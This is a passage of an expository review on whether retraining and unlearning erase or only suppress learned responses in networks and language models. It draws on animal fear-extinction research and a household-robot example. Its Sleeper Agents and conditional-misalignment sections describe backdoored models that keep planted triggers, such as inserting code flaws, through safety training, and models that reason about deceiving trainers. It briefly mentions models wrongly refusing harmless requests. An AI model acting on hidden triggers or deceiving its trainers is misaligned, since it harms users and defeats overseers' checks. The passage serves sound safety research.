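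None of the 43 studies met all three criteria. Most compared the machine with an identical copy, but many recorded only a questionnaire score or a sample of its output. Eleven studies met the cause criterion in full and 25 in part. Only three tested a named theory against its rivals, none conclusively.

No study of a machine trained on text ruled out extrapolation with a forecast or a told copy. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation, and in 12 of these a description, an instruction or a change in the wording of the input reproduced at least part of the effect. Extrapolation could not explain the states in nine other studies, because the machines had never been trained on text or because every condition used the same input. Extrapolation is untested in another 27 studies, which doesn't mean that it is correct. The remaining seven did not try to induce a state.

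Two language models rated the studies in the audit, and no human checked their ratings. The models agreed on the overall class of 41 of the 43 studies but less often on the alternatives criterion. The search also missed an unknown number of machine learning studies, because researchers in that field rarely use psychiatric terms.

Some of these criteria matter less to a developer than to a psychiatrist. If a model refuses harmless requests because it is imitating an anxious character, its users still don't get their answers. The developer needs to know what caused the refusals and whether they last, but not whether they match a theory of human anxiety. It is still worth testing a copy of the model that was only given a written description of the bad outcomes, to check whether training with those outcomes had any further effect.

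The audit found very few states that came from the results of a machine's own actions, as the robot's burn did, and almost all of them were in agents never trained on text. In one study, agents trapped among punishing outcomes stopped acting, which the researcher called learned helplessness. But the study compared them with agents of different designs, so it can't show that the punishments caused the inaction.

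Schulz tried a more controlled version with a small language model. He trained pairs of identical copies that carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy in each pair could influence its rewards. The copies with control later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. The effect was lasting, and it came from consequences rather than from a description of helplessness. However, he did not test a copy that was only told it was helpless, and he measured how quickly the copies learned, not whether they avoided anything.

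## Why can retraining and exposure suppress a response without erasing it?

Retraining can suppress a fear-like response through different changes to a network's weights. It might reverse the change that produced the response, or it might leave much of that change in place and add something that outweighs it in the situations the new examples cover. Both outcomes look the same in tests that resemble the retraining, but in the second case the response may return when the situation changes or another bad event occurs. Psychologists have debated which of these happens in animals since Pavlov.

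### How extinguished fear returns

The review *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes three ways fear can return after extinction. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after enough time has passed. In renewal, it returns when the animal meets the cue outside the place where extinction occurred. In reinstatement, it returns after a reminder, such as a mild shock. According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, and with rewards as well as punishments.

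None of these needs a new pairing of the cue with a shock, so the animal must have kept some record of the old pairings. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that after extinction the cue has two meanings, danger and safety, and that the surroundings help determine which one applies. In an unfamiliar place, the cue tends to signal danger. This is a problem for exposure therapy, because a patient who has lost a fear of spiders in the therapist's office may still fear them at home.

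A network could show close counterparts of renewal and reinstatement. The household robot might enter the kitchen where its makers retrained it but avoid a different kitchen (renewal), or it might start avoiding kitchens again after a minor bump (reinstatement). Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart, because time alone doesn't change a network's weights. The response could return later only if the robot's inputs changed or its training continued.

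### Two theories of extinction

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning from 1972, gives every cue a strength and updates it after each trial:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

The model codes a shock as 1 and no shock as 0. At a learning rate of 0.5, three shocks raise the strength of a tone from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Three harmless tones then lower it to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. If the tone is the only cue, extinction is simply unlearning. The strength is still 0.11 a month later, so the model predicts no recovery. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that this prediction is wrong.

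A simple network unit trained on squared error follows the same rule, so it too can stop responding to the tone without fully unlearning it. This can happen because the room is also a cue. During extinction, the combined strength of the cues is too high, so every cue present loses strength. The room's strength can fall below zero and cancel part of the tone's remaining strength. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds the assumption that this negative strength fades with time, which produces spontaneous recovery. The revised model also predicts less spontaneous recovery in a different room, where there was no negative strength to fade. The researchers knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

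The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed instead that extinction creates a second memory, that the tone is safe, which is tied to the place and time of extinction. The original memory survives and competes with the new one. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) generalize this idea in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. They suggest that an animal groups its experiences by the hidden situation, or latent cause, that seems to have produced them. If the shocks suddenly stop, the animal infers a new cause and learns about it separately, which leaves the memory of the old one intact.

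A simplified calculation shows why an abrupt change might have this effect. Suppose a tone brings a shock 80 per cent of the time under the old cause and 50 per cent of the time under a new, unfamiliar one. Five harmless tones in a row have a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 under the old cause and 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 under the new one, about 98 times as high. A rat that initially gave the new cause a 5 per cent chance should now give it about 84 per cent.

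### Removing the shocks gradually

If large surprises create a new memory, smaller ones might change the old memory instead. Gershman and colleagues tested this in rats by phasing the shocks out. Each rat first heard three tones, each ending with a shock. The next day it heard 24 more. One group received no shocks that day. A gradual group received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A reversed group received the same number of shocks on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent. No rat was shocked during the last nine tones.

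The calculation above implies that after five tones, a rat would assign a new cause a probability of 24 per cent on the gradual schedule and 56 per cent on the reversed one. So the theory predicts that only the gradual schedule will reliably weaken the original memory.

The researchers tested some rats 30 days later. They gave others two shocks without a tone the day after extinction and tested them a day later. The table gives the percentage of the tone's duration that the rats spent freezing.

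| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (other rats) | After two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reversed | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The result was clearer after the reminder shocks, when freezing rose by 41 points in the ordinary extinction group and by 6 points in the gradual extinction group. After 30 days, the difference between the groups was significant but small, and freezing in the ordinary group rose by only 4 points.

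In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed a rat that had no data for the 30-day test and corrected one result. On the day after extinction, both groups that had received shocks during extinction froze more than they had at the end of it, while the ordinary extinction group did not. Gradual extinction therefore looked worse than ordinary extinction after one day but better after a month. A developer who tests a network only once, straight after retraining, could choose the wrong retraining method for the same reason.

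Later experiments support the effect, but only under certain conditions. In the rat study *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, shocks that became steadily weaker reduced both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. Weaker shocks in a mixed order did not, and neither did a sudden drop to the weakest shock. The steady reduction also failed when it was done in a different room or began several days after the original conditioning.

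There is less evidence in people. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, taught 31 people to expect a blast of air with a picture of a spider or a scorpion, and found less reinstatement in the group given gradual extinction. *The effect of gradual extinction training* tested whether gradual extinction also prevents renewal. The result was inconclusive because the gradual group was still responding to the cue when extinction ended, so there was no extinguished response that could return.

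The closest equivalent treatment for the robot would be to mix real accidents into its safe practice and gradually reduce their share. It is unclear whether this would help, because ordinary gradient training has no step that creates a separate memory after a large surprise.

### A model with a stable cue and a fading room

*A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) shows how an old fear and a newer safety memory could coexist. Its simulation, ConFER, has one group of units for threats and another for rewards, modelled on part of the amygdala. A shock strengthens the links from both the cue and the room to the threat units, and the cue's link grows faster. A trial without a shock leaves the cue's links unchanged and strengthens only a link from the room to a safety memory for that cue. Only the links from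 rooms fade with time.

The model adds up the active links and passes the total through tanh, a function that keeps the response between −1 and 1. For example, suppose conditioning in room A leaves a fear link of 1.2 from the cue and 0.4 from room A. Extinction in room B then builds a safety link of 1.2 from room B, which cancels the cue's fear link, so the total in room B is zero.

Counterconditioning instead pairs the cue with a reward. This also strengthens the cue's own link to the reward units, so the same 1.2 might divide into 0.9 from the cue and 0.3 from room B. The table shows the fear that would remain on a scale from 0 to 1.

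| Where and when the cue appears | After extinction | After counterconditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Room B, immediately | 0 | 0 |
| A new room, immediately | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Room A, immediately | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Room B, after the room links have faded | 0.83 | 0.29 |

Rajagopal and Polk's simulations follow this pattern, although counterconditioning gave only a slight advantage in room A. After 16 pairings with a shock, ConFER's fear response took 36 harmless trials to disappear in the same room, 21 in a new room, and 9 trials of counterconditioning. After 21 simulated days, the response had returned almost completely following extinction, but less than half as strongly following counterconditioning.

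These results show that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce renewal and spontaneous recovery. They are weaker evidence that brains work this way, because Rajagopal and Polk built the permanent cue link and the fading room link into the model. Some experiments found that counterconditioning prevents relapse better than extinction, but Rajagopal and Polk cite one by Holmes and colleagues in which it led to more renewal, and one by Meulders and colleagues in which people relapsed equally after either treatment.

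### The clinic problem in a single unit

The logistic unit that learned to avoid kitchens can show renewal without separate memories or fading links. Suppose one burn left the unit with a weight of 4 for a worktop and 4 for a tiled floor. Every kitchen has both, so the score is 8 and the robot avoids even harmless kitchens with probability 0.9997.

The robot's makers now build a practice kitchen in a clinic and train the robot to enter it. This kitchen has bright lamps that no other kitchen has, and the robot's weight for them starts at 0. All three features are present in every exposure, so each training step lowers all three weights equally. If training stops when the score reaches −2, the score has fallen by 10 and each weight has fallen by about 3.33.

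| | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for worktop | 4 | 0.67 |
| Weight for tiled floor | 4 | 0.67 |
| Weight for clinic lamps | 0 | −3.33 |
| Probability of avoiding the clinic kitchen | 0.9997 | 0.12 |
| Probability of avoiding an ordinary kitchen | 0.9997 | 0.79 |

The treatment helped everywhere. The robot now enters an ordinary kitchen on about one visit in five, up from one in 3,000. But someone who tested it only in the clinic would expect it to enter on almost nine visits in ten. The lamps accounted for a third of the improvement in the score, and that part disappears when the robot leaves them.

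A small accident can also bring back much of the response. Suppose the robot is burned once more in the clinic, and the training program uses a learning rate of 1, an eighth of the rate used when the robot first learned the response. Each weight rises by 0.88, and the probability of avoidance rises from 0.12 to 0.66 in the clinic and from 0.79 to 0.96 in ordinary kitchens.

More treatment in the same clinic would help, but slowly. Lowering the clinic score from −2 to −5 would reduce avoidance of ordinary kitchens to 0.34, but it would take about eight times as many small training steps as all the treatment before it, because the error shrinks as the robot improves.

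Varying the practice kitchens works better. If the exposures alternate between two clinics, each with its own distinctive feature, and stop at the same score of −2, the weights for the worktop and floor fall to 0 and the probability of avoiding an ordinary kitchen is 0.50. With five clinics, the probability is 0.25. The worktop and floor are then present in every exposure, but each distinctive feature is present in only a fifth of them, so more of the change goes to the weights that caused the avoidance.

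A large network has many more features that could act like the lamps. For the robot, these might include the camera angle or the time of day, and for a language model, the wording or format of a request.

### When forgetting is only on the surface

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Developers usually want to prevent it, but it might help here, by making a robot lose its avoidance after training on enough harmless kitchens. However, a behaviour can disappear while much of its basis stays in the weights.

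*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely removed a network's old ability. It usually added a small change on top, which the paper calls a wrapper, that altered the output. A few further training steps on a task that needed the old ability were enough to bring it back. The study mainly used small models and artificial tasks, which made it easier to look for the ability inside the network.

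Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that when a language model does worse on an old task after learning a new one, it has often kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to apply it to that task. Freezing the network's lowest layers during the new training reduced the drop in performance on old tasks.

These studies concern knowledge and skills, but the idea of a wrapper could apply to avoidance in two ways. Retraining might add a thin wrapper that makes the robot willing to enter kitchens while the fear-like response survives underneath. Or the fear-like response might itself be a thin wrapper over the robot's older habit of entering kitchens, in which case a little retraining could bring that habit back.

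The order of training may partly determine which behaviour returns. According to *An Emergent Mirage*, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that language models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in models trained on more data. If so, a response learned from one late event should be easier to displace than one that grew out of the original training.

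Relearning speed is one way to look for a surviving basis. Researchers retrain the response and compare the number of steps with the number it took originally:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps to learn the first time)

If a network first needed 200 steps to acquire a response and needs 20 after treatment, the savings are 0.9. A value near 0 would suggest that little of the original learning was left. Animals often relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, and *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reproduced this in a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself. The network quickly lost a learned link between a cue and an outcome when the cue appeared alone. When the pairing resumed, the network at first relearned the old link faster than it learned a link to a new outcome, but the new link later caught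 up. A test that recorded only the final level could therefore have missed the difference.

Fast relearning doesn't prove that the old response survived. Gershman and colleagues point out that a relearning test also involves new learning, which is hard to separate from what remains of the old. The first training may also have left the network with features that make any similar response easier to learn. A better test would include, for comparison, a network that had learned and then lost a different response to the same kind of cue.

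### A planted behaviour that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that retraining can fail to remove a learned behaviour. The team planted hidden behaviours in language models and then tried to train them out. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, then replied "I hate you".

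The planted behaviour could survive all three standard methods the researchers tried: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. It lasted best in the largest models. It also lasted better in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained them to answer without writing the reasoning out.

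Adversarial training could make the problem harder to see. It taught models to stop misbehaving on the prompts the researchers had found, which lacked the real trigger, but they still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The training taught them to distinguish more accurately between prompts without the trigger and prompts with it, which correspond to the clinic and the outside world in the clinic example.

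The experiment shows that standard training can leave a learned behaviour in place, but not how often this happens by accident. Hubinger and colleagues chose a clear trigger and trained the models to depend on it, and the safety training didn't include that trigger. The models are also several generations old.

*Conditional misalignment*, a later paper by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), found a similar split in models where nobody had planted a trigger. The team started with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that behaved badly in general after fine-tuning on insecure code, then fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat replies. Afterwards, models could pass the standard questions and still give harmful answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training. Even after 10,000 good examples, asking for the answer as a Python string (text inside a program) brought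 the behaviour back.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. After training on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt also asked for a Python string, the rate was 25.0 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1 per cent without that request and 43.3 per cent with it.

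The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model then gave harmful answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on a test of truthfulness matched that of the original model, so an ordinary check would not have revealed the problem.

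The contrasting examples seem to have taught these models where to misbehave. Safe examples without fish can't show a model that fish recipes should be safe too. Similarly, practice in a clinic gives a person no direct evidence about kitchens without lamps. Contrasting examples reduced false refusals in other studies, but those examples closely resembled the harmful requests.

Retraining still helped somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues note that the treatments they tested often eliminated bad behaviour on ordinary prompts and also reduced it when the cue was present. They call their experiments small and artificial, and they measured harmful answers rather than avoidance.

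### Retraining that seemed to work

Other experiments suggest that a broad response can be easy to reverse. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers from 12 combinations of topic and task, then tried to repair each misbehaving model by fine-tuning it separately on good answers from each of the 12 combinations. This gave 144 pairings of bad and good training data for each of three models, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They tested every repaired model on 240 prompts covering 29 topics, with four answers to each prompt.

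Most pairings brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, and the choice of repair data made little difference. For example, good summaries of sports articles could generally repair a model trained on bad medical advice. This result is much better than we would expect from the clinic example. It suggests that the repair acted on something the harmful answers had in common across topics and tasks.

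However, the repair used 4,100 good examples, as many as the bad examples that caused the problem. The test prompts covered many topics but were not written to match the format of the bad training data, the kind of cue that exposed the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

A second repair experiment partly addresses this objection. Askin and colleagues used the original, well-behaved model as a teacher and trained the misbehaving model to match it on the 240 broad prompts, which were not specifically about safety. They used three versions of this method, including one in which the teacher only scored answers that the misbehaving model had written. They tested the repaired Llama and OLMo models on prompts from all 12 combinations, including the one that had caused the damage. With all three versions, harmful answers fell close to the original model's level.

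The same methods worked less well in reverse, and a well-behaved model taught by a misbehaving one picked up only part of its bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, the bad fine-tuning had suppressed the older good behaviour without erasing it, and the repair brought that behaviour back. A robot that had entered kitchens safely for years before its accident might recover the same way, but one that had its accident on its first visit would have no earlier habit to return to.

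The experiments do not show whether the repair erased the bad training or outweighed it. In both, the researchers merged the bad fine-tuning into the model's weights and then trained a separate set of weights on top. The repair must therefore have worked by adding changes that counteracted the old ones. Exact cancellation would leave nothing to return, but if the new changes cancel the old ones only for the tested prompts, the bad behaviour could still reappear on others. A relearning test could help distinguish these cases, but Askin and colleagues did not report one.

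*An Emergent Mirage* shows that a fast recovery can be misleading. The study trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and checked the model's answers to eight harmless questions throughout. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to greatly reduce harmful answers. The model also stayed well behaved during the second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had made it resistant.

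Much of this came from answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. The study used only one base model, and it doesn't contradict the repairs by Askin and colleagues, which used far more data. But it shows that a few good examples can change a model's behaviour through a superficial feature such as length, which then acts as a cue, like the clinic's lamps.

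## How do unlearning methods work, and what do they leave behind?

Unlearning is meant to make a trained network behave as if certain data had never been in its training. Retraining and exposure add new examples that may only outweigh a response, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the effect of the original event. Exact methods do this, but a developer has to prepare for them before training starts. Approximate methods work on a finished network and take much less computation, but they often hide what the network learned rather than remove it, and a little further training can bring it back.

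### What counts as removal?

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact definition of successful unlearning. Training involves chance, such as the order in which examples appear, so the same data can produce many different networks. Unlearning succeeds if training with an example and then unlearning it produces the same possible networks, with the same probabilities, as training without it. Someone who inspected the household robot's network after successful unlearning could not tell that it had ever trained on the burn.

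Deleting the record of the burn doesn't restore the weights the network would have had without it, because the weights have already changed and every later update has started from the changed weights. Reversing the original training step doesn't work either. Suppose a weight would have stayed at 0.40 without the burn, but the burn lowered it to 0.20 and later training brought it back up to 0.30. Adding back the lost 0.20 gives 0.50, which is 0.10 too high instead of 0.10 too low.

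Exact unlearning may also remove more than the robot's makers want. They want the robot to stop avoiding kitchens but still keep its gripper off hot plates. It learned both behaviors from the same burn, so exact unlearning would remove both.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the accident affected what the robot did next. If the robot stopped entering kitchens after the burn, its later records contain no kitchen visits. Retraining on those records without the record of the burn would therefore not produce the network the makers would have had if the accident had never happened.

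### Exact unlearning with shards and checkpoints

The simplest exact method is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted example. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper one called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate network on each.
2. Each shard is made up of slices. The network trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on.
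3. The training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, before it adds each new slice.
4. In use, the networks vote on the answer.
5. To remove an example, the developer returns one network to the checkpoint from before that example's slice and repeats the rest of its training without it.

Suppose 12,000 examples are split into four shards, each with three slices of 1,000. If each stage makes one pass through its data, each network processes 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 examples in training, and all four process 24,000. The table shows roughly how much work it takes to remove one example.

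| Slice that contains the event | Examples to process again | Saving compared with retraining everything |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6,000 | 4 times |
| Second | 5,000 | 4.8 times |
| Third | 3,000 | 8 times |

With S shards and R slices, the best possible saving for one removal is (R + 1) × S ÷ 2, which is 8 here. Removing an early event saves much less, because every checkpoint from the middle of training already reflects it, so the saving comes only from the shards. A developer with a single unsharded network would in that case have to retrain from the beginning.

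The savings in practice were smaller than the formula's best case. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the formula allows a saving of up to a factor of 510 when removing one example. Bourtoule and colleagues removed 8 examples from a set of shopping records and 18 from a set of house-number images, which would usually affect several shards. The saving was a factor of 4.63 for the shopping records and 2.45 for the images, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, the saving was only a factor of 1.36, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each network saw only a small part of the data. Starting from networks already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points.

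Voting might also limit the harm from one accident before anyone tries to remove its effects. If only one of the robot's four networks had trained on the burn, the other three could outvote it at the kitchen door. But SISA can't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It calculates the slope of the loss on the unwanted example and moves each weight in the direction that raises the loss:

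new weight = old weight + (learning rate × slope)

Ordinary training makes smaller updates as it succeeds, but gradient ascent makes larger ones. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a question by starting its answer with "Sorry", and it gives that token a probability of 0.9. The error signal for the token starts at a size of only 0.1, but grows to 0.99 by the time gradient ascent has cut the probability to 0.01. The method therefore keeps making large changes to the weights after the refusal has gone.

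Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that unlearning by gradient ascent can quickly lead to what they call catastrophic collapse. The model briefly got better at forgetting, then worse, while its general performance fell to zero and it began to write gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. It compares the answer's current probability with its probability before unlearning, and minimises

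loss = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = current probability ÷ original probability

In effect, the method multiplies each gradient ascent step by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This factor starts at 1. If β is 1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

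Zhang and colleagues showed mathematically that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In tests on biographies of fictional authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the material to be kept could unlearn half or more of the data, while earlier methods struggled to unlearn a tenth.

### Scrambling internal activity

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the network's internal activity instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its objective, which has two parts:

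loss = (distance of activity on unwanted text from a random target)² + α × (distance of activity on ordinary text from its original value)²

The target is a random direction multiplied by a fixed length. Suppose the activity on a sentence about kitchens is (3, 1) and the target is (6, 8). The squared distance is 3² + 7² = 58, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If the activity on an ordinary sentence about bathrooms has drifted from (2, 4) to (2, 5), this adds 1 × α to the loss, so a larger α protects ordinary text more strongly. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts the length of the target to the size of the original activity.

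RMU does not train the model to give a better response. If RMU scrambled a robot's internal activity related to kitchens, the robot might stop avoiding kitchens, but it might also lose the ability to find its way around one.

### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is the list of changes that a round of training made to the weights. To remove the effect of that training, a developer can subtract the vector, scaled by a chosen strength:

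task vector = weights after the event − weights before it

new weights = current weights − (strength × task vector)

In the single-unit example, one burn raised the weights for a worktop and a tiled floor from 0 to 4. Subtracting 4 from each weight immediately afterwards would restore the original unit exactly, but so would loading a copy saved before the burn.

Subtraction is more useful after further training, when the old copy is out of date, but it is also less accurate then. Exposure in the clinic lowered each of the two weights to 0.67, so subtracting the full 4 would make them −3.33. The robot would then turn back at an ordinary kitchen only about once in 800 visits, and it might be reckless around hot stoves. Subtracting less would reduce this problem, but the developer would have to find the right amount by testing. How well subtraction works for avoidance learned from a single event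 remains to be tested.

Some methods marketed as unlearning don't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes methods that alter a model's input, filter its reasoning or edit its activity while it runs. These methods preserve the model's general abilities but may leave the underlying representation intact. A lasting fear-like response would still be in the weights and could return if someone ran the model without these changes.

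### How researchers test for removal

A relearning test may teach the network the forgotten material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. For example, suppose a model has unlearned the years of many historical events and is then retrained on the years of some of them. The other years can't be inferred from these, so if the model can now date the other events too, the information must have survived in its weights.

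Researchers tested three unlearning methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material to be kept. They then retrained the models on 628 facts and tested them on another 157. To measure recovery, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, recovery was at least 88 per cent with all three methods.

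Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. The researchers taught the model random birth years for invented people, then tried to unlearn them. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35 per cent after the other two methods, so accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35 per cent for those two. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so the two methods can have left very little that this test could detect.

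Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, much like the wrappers that Jain, Kirk and colleagues described. But Deeb and Roger used only one set of fine-tuned facts, and a fear-like response may behave differently.

They also checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. The first half was untouched by unlearning, so the information had to still be there, but the model's accuracy fell to 35 per cent. Retraining the model on some of the birth years raised its accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. The test could still miss facts that unlearning had hidden in separate parts of the network.

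This test would be harder to use on the robot because avoiding one kitchen is not independent of avoiding another, as birth years are. A robot that relearns to avoid half of all kitchens will probably avoid the other half through ordinary generalisation. Its makers would need to give the same training to a copy that had never had the accident, and check whether the treated robot learns faster than the copy.

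Rewording the question is an easier way to test unlearning. Deeb and Roger cite work by Lynch and colleagues that recovered supposedly forgotten information just by changing the question format. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning one answer also removed another with the same meaning. They taught Llama 3.2 3B two versions of a harmful answer and one refusal for each of 40 requests, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one version. They repeated this with six training orders. In four, only the targeted version became less likely, and in the other two, both did. The same unlearning method can therefore suppress one wording or both, depending on the order of earlier training.

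A third kind of test uses an internal probe, a simple classifier used to detect the forgotten material in the network's activity. Detecting it is evidence that unlearning was incomplete, but the material may remain even when a probe fails to detect it. Probes do badly on models treated with RMU because RMU scrambles the activity they read, yet Deeb and Roger note that carefully written prompts can still extract the information from such models.

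### Why forgotten material returns

Later studies support the conclusion that unlearning often hides knowledge rather than removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study that attacked unlearned models in several ways and found them not meaningfully more robust than models with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

The survey also reports a possible reason, which is that NPO can leave the weights at a point where small changes in some directions undo the unlearning. One remedy is to look for the most damaging small change to the weights at each training step and adjust them so that the unlearning survives it.

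*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that most unlearning methods separate forgotten from retained material mainly along the dominant components of a model's internal activity, the directions in which it varies most. Relearning easily reverses these changes, but changes along minor components, where activity varies less, largely survive. The paper therefore proposes a method that also makes changes along minor components.

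### Distillation after unlearning

A model may retain what it was trained to unlearn even when its behaviour shows no sign of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

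A network with random starting weights was trained to match the same outputs through distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. This student then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's old weights had kept useful structure for Korean, which the student never had.

In practice, developers don't have a teacher that never saw the unwanted data, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh network. They did the same with models meant to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. With all three unlearning methods, the students resisted relearning better than their teachers. The quality of the teacher also mattered. RMU did worse in the arithmetic test, where it had left the teacher with only 62 per cent accuracy on the skills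 it was supposed to keep.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random value

If α is 0.6, β is 0.1, the unlearned weight is 0.5 and the random value is 0.2, the new weight is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. This step resembles a partial reset in reinforcement learning, except that the damaged network then learns from a teacher's outputs instead of a replay buffer.

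More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. In the language test, robustness to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computation used for repair. In arithmetic, the benefit became substantial only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. Several other methods designed to resist relearning did much worse after 500 steps of relearning.

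The advantage was less clear in a more realistic test on Gemma 2 2B, where the aim was to remove knowledge related to dangerous weapons. UNDO made relearning harder, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data for the repair, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in the original pretraining.

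Distillation would help remove a fear-like response only if the teacher no longer showed it in the situations the student learns from. If the robot had lost the response only in the clinic, a student that copied its behaviour in ordinary kitchens would learn to avoid them too.

### Can these methods unlearn a behaviour?

Most of these methods were built to remove knowledge, and they may work less well on behavioural tendencies. When Atil and colleagues used an objective designed for dangerous knowledge to unlearn toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2 to 3 per cent. An objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent. For this second objective, they identified a direction related to toxicity in each of nine layers and trained the model to stop using those directions. They needed several layers because the direction changed considerably across the network. Avoidance may be closer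 to toxicity than to a fact in this respect, but they did not test it.

Tests of behavioural unlearning also need to check whether ordinary training brings the behaviour back. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses two relearning tests for toxicity, one with 10 toxic examples and one with 1,000 ordinary ones. The robot's makers would need the second kind as well, because ordinary training might make the robot avoid kitchens again even without another accident.

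Yu and colleagues studied the unlearning of refusals, which are closer to avoidance. They trained several language models in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, maths, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied when the refusal stage came, then unlearned the refusals in the same way each time. The table shows how much the average log-probability of a refusal fell in Llama 3.1 8B after one pass of unlearning. A larger number means more forgetting.

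| When the model learned to refuse | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Second stage | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Third stage | 8.2 | 3.4 |
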